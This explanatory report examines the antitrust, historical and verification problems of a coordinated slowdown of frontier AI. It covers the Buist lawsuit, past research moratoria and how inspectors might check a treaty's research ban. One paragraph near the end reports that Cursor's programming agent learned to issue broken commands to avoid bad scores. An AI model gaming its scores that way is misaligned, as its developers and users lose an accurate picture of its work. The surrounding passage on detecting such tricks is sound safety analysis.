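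A common testing standard is also fairly easy to defend, because it saves duplicated work and lets customers compare products. It becomes harder to defend if the leading companies write a test that smaller ones can't afford to run, or if they agree not to sell any model that fails. Each company could instead decide for itself what to do when its model fails, but the standard would then do little to slow a company that wanted to carry on.

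#### A pause after a failed test

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the most detailed plan for a joint pause. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a biological weapon. A developer whose model failed would stop training it, hold back similar models, restrict access to any already in use and stop publishing related research. Other developers, once notified, would do the same with their own similar models. Work would resume after an investigation, once the models met a safety threshold.

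They describe four versions of the plan. The last column of the table follows Felstead's analysis.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor that every developer hires | The auditor | Medium |
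| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Very low |

The pausing agreement is the legally riskiest version because competitors sign a contract that limits what they develop, then decide together when to resume. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notifications and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Voluntary pausing avoids this problem, but Alaga and Schuett like it least because nothing forces a company to take part.

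Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. Each developer would sign a contract with the auditor rather than with its competitors. Alaga and Schuett are not antitrust experts, but they think involving a third party might avoid some of the legal problems. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

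The case against Apple supports his caution. When Apple began selling e-books, it signed separate contracts with five publishers, but federal courts found that it had organised a single price-fixing conspiracy among them. An auditor would have a much better purpose than Apple did, but separate contracts alone would not protect the companies.

#### A fixed limit on training

The hardest arrangement to defend would probably be an agreement among the companies not to train any model with more than a certain amount of compute before 2028. That limit would apply even to a model that had passed every test, whereas a pause after a failed test responds to a particular danger and ends when the developers have dealt with it.

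The companies could argue that compute is only an input to their models, and that they could still compete to make better models with the same amount. This is true, since many recent improvements have come from post-training. But the more they can improve models under a compute limit, the less the limit would slow progress. A court would probably also ask why they had agreed to the limit, and their answer would be that they wanted capabilities to grow more slowly.

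### The class action against four AI companies

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

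The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in a federal court in northern California. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs make a single claim under section 1, that the four companies agreed to restrain the output and quality of competing products. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their losses).

Most antitrust plaintiffs can point to a price that went up. These plaintiffs argue instead that subscribers are paying for continuing improvements as well as today's model, and so lose money if the improvements slow down while the price stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the errand example above.

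The plaintiffs describe an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and his competitors' supportive posts were the acceptance. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

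Amodei had asked for legal permission, writing that some safety conversations between competitors would need a waiver from antitrust law. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent. An honest company unsure of the law would also ask for permission, so the request is weak evidence of bad faith. Its use in the lawsuit may still discourage other companies from asking in public.

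The plaintiffs object to competitors arranging a slowdown among themselves. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

#### Weak points in the case

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour that companies could have chosen separately. Neither Amodei's essay nor the replies from Hassabis and Musk set a speed for anyone. OpenAI committed to admitting outside evaluators, but evaluators don't limit what a company sells. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it points to private contact. However, it did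 not mention SpaceXAI, and work on safety need not include a deal about speed.

The plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving harm. Levine reports that they concede any slowdown has not yet shown up in products, since models take months to develop. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sold new models in the autumn, which makes this argument harder to believe. The plaintiffs would have to show that better models would have arrived without the agreement.

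If the plaintiffs won, the damages would depend on guesses about those missing improvements. Suppose 10 million people paid $20 a month for a year, and a court decided that slower progress had cost them 5% of the value. They would have lost $120 million, and the court would award triple that, $360 million. OpenAI could easily afford that. An injunction could matter more, because it might prohibit much more cooperation than a joint slowdown.

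By 3 October the plaintiffs had served the complaint on all four companies, but none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. No judge had certified a class, which the plaintiffs need before they can represent other subscribers. The court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

In another antitrust case, ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the users' claims to private arbitration. The dismissal is only a weak guide to how *Buist* will end, because an agreement among competitors raises different questions from a contract with a supplier.

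### What the companies want from Washington

In 2024, well before the lawsuit, Anthropic told a US government agency that regulators should issue guidance on how AI companies may lawfully coordinate on safety. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI had asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could violate antitrust law. At about the same time, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work on safety. These positions are compatible, because companies can already do a lot of safety work lawfully, and OpenAI may have wanted clarity only about the rest.

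Amodei's waiver would let competitors discuss safety, perhaps including how fast to develop AI, but they could need separate permission to adopt a joint limit on that pace.

Congress may not grant even a narrow antitrust exemption. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. He feared they would collude and stifle competition.

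President Trump's support for the White House Accord would not necessarily protect a slowdown agreement either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The Accord is easier to defend because it covers safety teams and audits, but companies that used it as a pretext for agreeing to slow down would still be at legal risk.

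### Guidance, an exemption or a mandate

The quickest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. They had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors until 2024, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Felstead wants the agencies to explain in any new guidelines when they would weigh a safety pause under the rule of reason. But guidance mostly describes what the agencies themselves will do, and it would not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist*.

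Congress could give firmer protection through a narrow exemption. A 1984 law, later expanded, offers a partial model by helping companies do research together. Courts must judge these joint projects under the rule of reason, and companies that register a project with the government pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit over it. The law would not protect a pause, because it covers joint research and excludes most agreements to restrict the research companies do separately. A new exemption could cover joint testing and temporary pauses after a failed test, without covering agreements about prices or customers.

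#### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

An exemption could help today's largest companies keep their lead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for one "a ruse". The plaintiffs in *Buist* point to Amodei's remark that coordination would preserve companies' commercial advantage. His wish to protect safer companies from careless ones may be sincere, but a cartel would also want to slow down without losing any advantage.

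Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its terms. Suppose one company's models score 100 on a capability measure and a smaller rival's score 60. If they agree that neither will go above 100, the smaller company can catch up. If they agree that each will improve by at most 10% a year, the scores after a year could be 110 and 66, which would widen the leader's advantage from 40 points to 44. Alaga and Schuett worry about the opposite abuse, in which a company that has fallen behind tries to trigger a pause to catch up.

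An exemption could reduce these risks if it had an expiry date, required public records of meetings and let an independent body set the limits. Each condition would make the arrangement more like ordinary regulation, so it would be less clear why the companies should make the agreement at all.

#### A rule that replaces the agreement

Felstead considers a legal mandate the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, each company would be obeying the law and would not need a promise from its competitors. The law would also cover companies that would never have joined a voluntary pact. Amodei's November proposal, which would let the government block a training run or a release, would work this way.

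Companies may campaign together for such a law, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. But they could not safely follow their own draft together before Congress passed it, and Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress would act soon. A mandate would also protect only the conduct it required. If the law required a 60-day wait before a company used a new model for research, and the companies privately agreed on 90, the extra 30 days would again expose them to antitrust risk.

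### The European position

An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their products. The European Union's main ban on anticompetitive agreements mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission used this ban to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

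The EU allows some restrictive agreements if they promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. A safety pause might qualify, but the companies would have to judge this themselves and defend their judgement later, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). EU guidelines offer some protection to competitors that set standards together, but only for sustainability. The Commission can still write informal letters about new legal questions, but these do not bind national courts. When Amodei asked the US government for a waiver, no company had asked the EU for anything similar.

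## Has research in other fields ever been halted?

Scientists and governments have stopped several kinds of research, some for months and some for decades. Many technologists would still call a joint slowdown by AI companies futile, even if the law allowed it, because they think somebody will always build whatever can be built. The past halts don't support so strong a claim, but most of them covered a small part of a field, and the people who had to stop usually lost little money or had something else they could do.

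### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined (or recombinant) DNA into living bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned Berg of the danger, and Berg dropped the experiment. A year later, a new method let ordinary laboratories combine DNA from almost any two organisms.

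In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments. These involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*. Other genetic research continued. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

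The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, recommended resuming most of the work under safety rules but keeping a few experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biology, made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants. The NIH relaxed them over the years as the danger turned out to be very small.

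Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, finds that scientists observed the moratorium mainly because of informal pressure, since nobody enforced it. They also feared that the government would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. On the last night of the conference, a law professor frightened them with a talk on their legal liability if anyone got hurt. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but voted against the conference's final statement.

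Little money was at stake in 1974, though some people already saw commercial possibilities. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method that November, during the moratorium, and the resulting patents eventually earned about $255 million in licence fees. Congress later considered restricting the research, but Berg believes the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban.

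Competition also gave researchers a reason to break the guidelines. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The team said it destroyed the material, and the breach became public only months later. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but they generally followed them more carefully than universities did because they had more money to spend on safety.

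We don't know whether the scientists would have given up the research if it had looked much more dangerous. Grace notes that some participants thought nobody should ever restrict science, and that researchers tended to worry about everyone's experiments except their own. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work.

### The pause on risky virus research

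Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2012 two teams drew wide attention for making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that work on the virus then stopped for a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

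The pause applied to funding and did not make the experiments illegal. The U.S. Government (2014) told researchers that it had stopped work under contracts but was only asking scientists with existing grants to pause. It had initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. By comparison, a single NIH institute had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that exceptions had allowed ten of them to continue.

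Some scientists wanted to carry on because they thought the work would save lives. KBIA (2014), a public radio station, reported that the pause had affected efforts to develop a small laboratory animal for studying MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East. Others found partial substitutes. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu teams, studied how mutations affected part of the virus without using live virus. He told CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that he planned to test the same mutations in live viruses once the pause ended (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

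Officials could not easily tell which projects fell under the pause. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes one disputed case. NIH managers flagged experiments proposed by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, but the agency decided that the pause did not cover them, largely because of EcoHealth's own assurances. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, but a funder that relies on grantees to describe their own work would struggle to catch a dishonest one.

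The U.S. Government (2014) originally aimed to end the pause in less than a year. It lasted more than three years, until December 2017, when the government replaced it with expert review of individual projects. Tom Inglesby, who runs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, would have preferred to see whether the reviews worked before the pause ended.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The ban includes attempts to create mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. A researcher whose project unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, or risk losing up to five years of funding. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work, though the government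 is considering further rules. The American Society for Microbiology objects, in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*, that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

### Limits on editing human embryos

Most countries that restrict embryo editing forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because the child could pass the changes on. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited this. Five of those 75 allowed possible exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it, according to Dalhousie University (2020). Fewer countries prohibited laboratory research on edited embryos. Of those surveyed, 23 prohibited it, 11 explicitly allowed it, and most had no specific policy.

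In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited baby followed. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The judges found that he and two colleagues had broken national rules "in seeking fame and wealth", according to DW's *China jails scientists for gene-edited babies* (2019).

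The authorities did not discover the pregnancies in time to prevent the births. KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* notes that he had forged ethics approvals. Several foreign scientists who had known of his plans did not report him. His punishment may have deterred others, but the ban was probably also easy to keep because few families needed the technique. The fathers in his experiment had HIV, and doctors already had safe ways to keep the virus from passing to a child. Most couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease can have their embryos screened instead of edited.

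Demand for heritable human genome editing may now be growing. In May 2025, three scientific and industry groups called for a ten-year global moratorium on it, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They repeated the call in November because companies were trying to make such editing seem normal. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing its method on cells and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui has left prison and is editing genes again, without support from the Chinese government.

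### Nuclear test bans

Governments wanted nuclear tests far more than anyone wanted gene-edited babies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. By the end of October, the Soviet Union had set off the largest bomb in history.

The three countries signed a more durable agreement in 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from fallout and other traces. It left out underground tests, partly because a small one can look like an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

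Nuclear testing then moved underground. The United States carried out more tests after the 1963 treaty than before it, so the treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race. France and China did not sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996. It has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Even so, after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea tested openly through the end of 2025.

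By the 1990s the main nuclear powers could stop testing nuclear weapons because they had data from about 2,000 explosions and could replace new tests with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. The United States still spends billions of dollars a year on these. Testing in secret had also become harder. A global network of sensors detected North Korea's first test in 2006, though the explosion was far smaller than the one at Hiroshima.

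### The biological weapons treaty

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought these weapons added little for a country with nuclear bombs, and that poorer countries might copy them cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons, but allows defensive work and has no inspectors.

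The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violations in 1992.

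The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical evidence for the fear that an agreement would restrain only honest countries. But the United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme, even after it publicly raised suspicions about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in 1980. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it had little to gain by copying the Soviet Union.

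### What made restraint last

| Case | What stopped | Money at stake | Could outsiders see cheating? | Substitute | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some experiments | Little at first | Sometimes, through colleagues and publications | Other genetic research | Safety rules after seven months |
| Risky virus work, 2014–17 | New US funding | Grants for about 20 projects | Only partly | Work without live viruses | Project reviews, then a funding ban in 2026 |
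| Embryo editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos | A small market so far | Rarely before a birth | Embryo screening | Mostly holding, with one confirmed breach |
| Nuclear tests | First tests above ground, later nearly all | Large military budgets | Easily above ground, less so below | Underground tests, then simulations | Few tests since 1998 |
| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiling | Military budgets | Hardly | Nuclear weapons | The US stopped, but the Soviet Union cheated |

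Restraint did not require all the favourable conditions at once. The ban on edited babies has mostly held, even though violations are hard to detect, because few people want to break it. Nuclear powers strongly wanted to test their weapons, but they largely stopped once they had a substitute for testing and could detect one another's explosions. Biological weapons were hard to detect, so the treaty depended on how much each country valued them, and Soviet leaders valued them more than Nixon did.

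### How common is restraint?

When Katja Grace wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), few people who worried about AI were considering a slowdown. Grace argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies because of safety or ethics. Grace's examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though these bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year.

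Grace also thinks people overestimate the economic pressure to develop new technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Countries can also hold back without a treaty if they have similar fears, as many did with embryo editing. Even a short delay could be valuable, because safety research would continue, and politics and public opinion might change.

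Critics can reply that delaying research in these fields meant giving up little compared with delaying AI. The recombinant DNA moratorium postponed a few kinds of experiment for seven months, and the 2014 pause affected about 20 projects. Grace concedes that biological and nuclear weapons may not be very useful. A halt to frontier AI would stop work that brings in tens of billions of dollars a year and that governments consider important to national power.

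This objection doesn't apply to some of Grace's examples. Decades without a strep A vaccine may have led to a great many deaths, and slower growth in nuclear power was expensive. But much of the harm fell on patients and electricity users, who had little say in the decisions. AI companies would bear much of the cost of a halt themselves, and they have the money and political influence to resist one.

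Grace answers that if building a certain kind of AI would probably kill everyone, including its makers, they have no more reason to build it than to build any other worthless machine. This argument is sound for anyone who is nearly certain of disaster. However, most company leaders think the danger is serious but far from certain, and their companies are already earning income from AI.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out in a comment on Grace's essay that the proposed ways of slowing AI, such as cutting investment in compute or moving people into safety work, vary widely. The historical cases vary just as much. The 2014 pause withheld public money, and most embryo rules restrict how the research is used. Neither is a precedent for stopping privately funded research across a whole field.

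### How AI compares

Money is the main reason AI research is harder to halt than recombinant DNA research was. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $137 million a day, and two days' revenue at that rate matches what the recombinant DNA patents earned in their lifetime. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests became involved, but those interests have been involved in AI for years. Most of Berg's colleagues depended on one public funder that could attach conditions to its grants, whereas much of frontier AI is paid for by private investors who want growth.

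AI is also already useful. In 1974 nobody relied on recombinant DNA for daily work, while more than a billion people now use chatbots. A halt to new training could leave those chatbots running and let companies keep improving the products they build around existing models. Grace suggests that narrow systems could still bring many of the medical benefits people hope for. These alternatives would serve users fairly well, but they would be less acceptable to a company that expects its rivals to train something better.

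It is hard to decide which research to stop when the same work can both create dangers and help people guard against them. Berg's committee could list the experiments it feared, but AI developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do after a training run. They also need capable models to study the dangers. Virologists similarly argue that gain-of-function experiments, which might start a pandemic, might also help people prepare for one. The US government responded to this problem in 2017 by starting to review projects individually, an approach similar to Amodei's proposal that officials be able to block a particular training run.

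The small number of leading AI companies makes it easier to agree on a slowdown. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who writes about catastrophic risks, suspects that agreement was easier at the 1975 Asilomar conference because the field was small, and that commercial pressure would make it harder today. About 150 scientists attended Asilomar, while the heads of fewer than ten companies decide on most of the largest AI training runs.

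Some cheating should be easier to detect with AI, because large data centres and their power supply are much harder to hide than a germ laboratory. But outsiders who can see a data centre still can't tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as they couldn't tell from the outside what Biopreparat's institutes were making. If the largest training runs were limited, companies might also put more effort into less visible work, such as post-training and better algorithms, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground after the 1963 test ban.

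## What would a halt to AI research have to restrict, and could anyone check it?

A ban on large training runs would be the easiest halt to check, but it would become much less effective within a few years. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and they can test many of their ideas on a few chips. A lasting halt would therefore have to restrict some research too, and inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from permitted research that looks almost the same.

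Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would restrict both (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with the treaty's ban on research.

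### What AI research needs

A government could restrict any of the things that researchers need, but some are much easier to see than others.

| Input | Possible restriction | What outsiders could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Limits on training runs, registration of chips | Large data centres, but rarely a few chips |
| Skilled people | Bans on certain work, interviews, monitoring | Who works where, but not always on what |
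| Ideas and papers | Review before publication, secrecy rules | Publications, but not private notes |
| Existing code and models | Better security, no new public releases | Downloads, but not what people do with them |
| Automated researchers | Limits on which models may run, and for what | Activity on monitored chips only |

Only a handful of companies can make the specialised chips used to train frontier models, so governments could track most new chips. But many experiments need very few of them. Scher cites a 2025 study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 models. Researchers developed about half of these methods with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, which is more than a hobbyist would spend, but a small company could afford it. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every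 cluster of this size.

An idea that works on eight chips often fails in a much larger model, so a secret team would eventually need to run a bigger, more visible test. It isn't publicly known how much a shortage of chips would slow such a team.

Skilled people are scarce. Estimates of how many matter to frontier research range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. About 300 inspectors, each holding four interviews a week, could talk to 30,000 researchers twice a year. A criminal ban would also deter many people from doing the research. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

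Governments have the least control over ideas. American law treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the US government used that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. AI methods would be at least as hard to keep secret, because thousands of people know the current ones and a new one may fit in a few lines of code.

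Models that do research would make a halt harder to check. Today a secret project needs experts, who talk, change jobs and sometimes report their employers. Scher points out that once models can do the whole job, a secret project needs only compute. Fewer people could then reveal it.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that restricts AI training runs according to their total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP. Members would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would monitor and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission.

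Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, so these limits would make it illegal to repeat that run. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned amount of computation. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had spent years solving AI safety problems.

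### Why a fixed limit on compute weakens

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. If a limit on training compute stays fixed for three years, a training run at the limit will then produce a model that would have needed eight times as much compute when the limit was set.

The real rate seems to be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 2024 study's estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

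Researchers disagree about the average rate of improvement. The 2024 study implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient in ten years, or 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.3 times a year, and finds that small training runs gained much less than large ones. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the ten-year gain could be as low as 20 times. An H100 can do that many operations in about ten seconds, so this figure has little direct bearing on a limit of 10²⁴. But it suggests that a low limit would weaken more slowly than a high one.

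Another way to measure the rate is to find newer models that match older ones with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that this can be very inaccurate over short periods. If a model comes out a month after another and matches it with a fifth of the compute, assuming the same gain every month for a year gives a total gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

All of these estimates predate the faster progress of 2026. METR found in October that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If efficiency gains had sped up in the same proportion everywhere, a threefold yearly gain would have become an eightfold one. The table shows how each rate would affect a fixed limit.

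| Yearly gain in efficiency | How much more generous after three years | Time until 100 times as generous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.35 times (smallest runs) | 2.5 times | 15 years |
| 2 times | 8 times | 6.6 years |
| 2.3 times | 11 times | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 8 times | 512 times | 2.2 years |

Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up. With a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² in three years, and the allowance of 16 chips to less than one. Chips also do about 1.3 times as much work per dollar each year. With both trends, equipment that matches a $500,000 cluster from 2025 would cost about $8,400 three years later. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research.

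If a ban cut research effort to a tenth, and progress slowed in proportion, the threefold gain would shrink to about 12% a year. The limit would then take 42 years to become 100 times as generous. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

A short halt could work without a ban on research, since a year of threefold progress would only triple what a fixed limit allows. After 20 years at that rate, the same limit would allow 3.5 billion times as much.

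### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

Eight of Scher's 28 methods deal with secret projects, 12 with organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five with chips that inspectors have already located. The other three aim to stop dangerous models and knowledge from being developed or spreading.

Whistleblowers are the first option for detecting secret projects. The US securities regulator gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers' families. Intelligence agencies could also look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Inspections on demand may be less useful than they sound. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a country can have any site inspected at short notice and the host cannot refuse, but no country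 has ever used this right.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves. Auditors could work at these companies full time, as federal inspectors have at every American nuclear plant since 1978. They would be like the evaluators Anthropic has already let in, except that they would answer to the treaty body and the company could not remove them.

No auditor could read all the code a large company writes. Scher suggests that an AI read it and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need proof that the AI had checked all the code, and a clever programmer might fool it. False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose the AI reviews 10,000 projects, of which 200 break the rules. If it catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of lawful projects, it will flag 190 violations and 490 lawful projects.

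Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on monitored chips. A secret team might develop a method on a few hidden chips but would need a large cluster to train a powerful model with it. An unfamiliar method in the code there would give inspectors good reason to suspect banned research. This check fails if a country has a large secret data centre, and Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem.

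Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. Governments could quickly start using whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, but ways of proving what a chip is doing need much more development. The ranking of the methods is informal, and nobody has tried them together on AI research.

### Work that serves both safety and capabilities

These methods work only if inspectors know what counts as a violation. Scher does not settle that question, and it may be harder than detecting violations.

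Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, partly to find out whether it is deceiving anyone. The same knowledge can help people design better models. In 2022 a Stanford-led team used small tests, inspired in part by Anthropic's interpretability work, to find out what some alternatives to the transformer lacked. The team then designed a more capable version.

Research on detecting cheating can also make AI both safer and more capable. When Cursor's programming agent learned to issue broken commands to avoid bad scores, it became less trustworthy and less useful. A detector for such tricks would make the agent safer, but it would also give Cursor more accurate scores to train on, so the next version would probably be better at programming.

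A regulator could use a set of problems to test whether a model can do AI research alone, which could be a sign that the model is dangerous. A developer could also train a model to solve similar problems.

If a law defined banned research by its purpose, a company could describe almost anything as safety work. A list of banned methods would be clearer, but it would miss whatever researchers invented next. Judging work by its results would often come too late, because nobody knows how much a method helps until someone has tried it.

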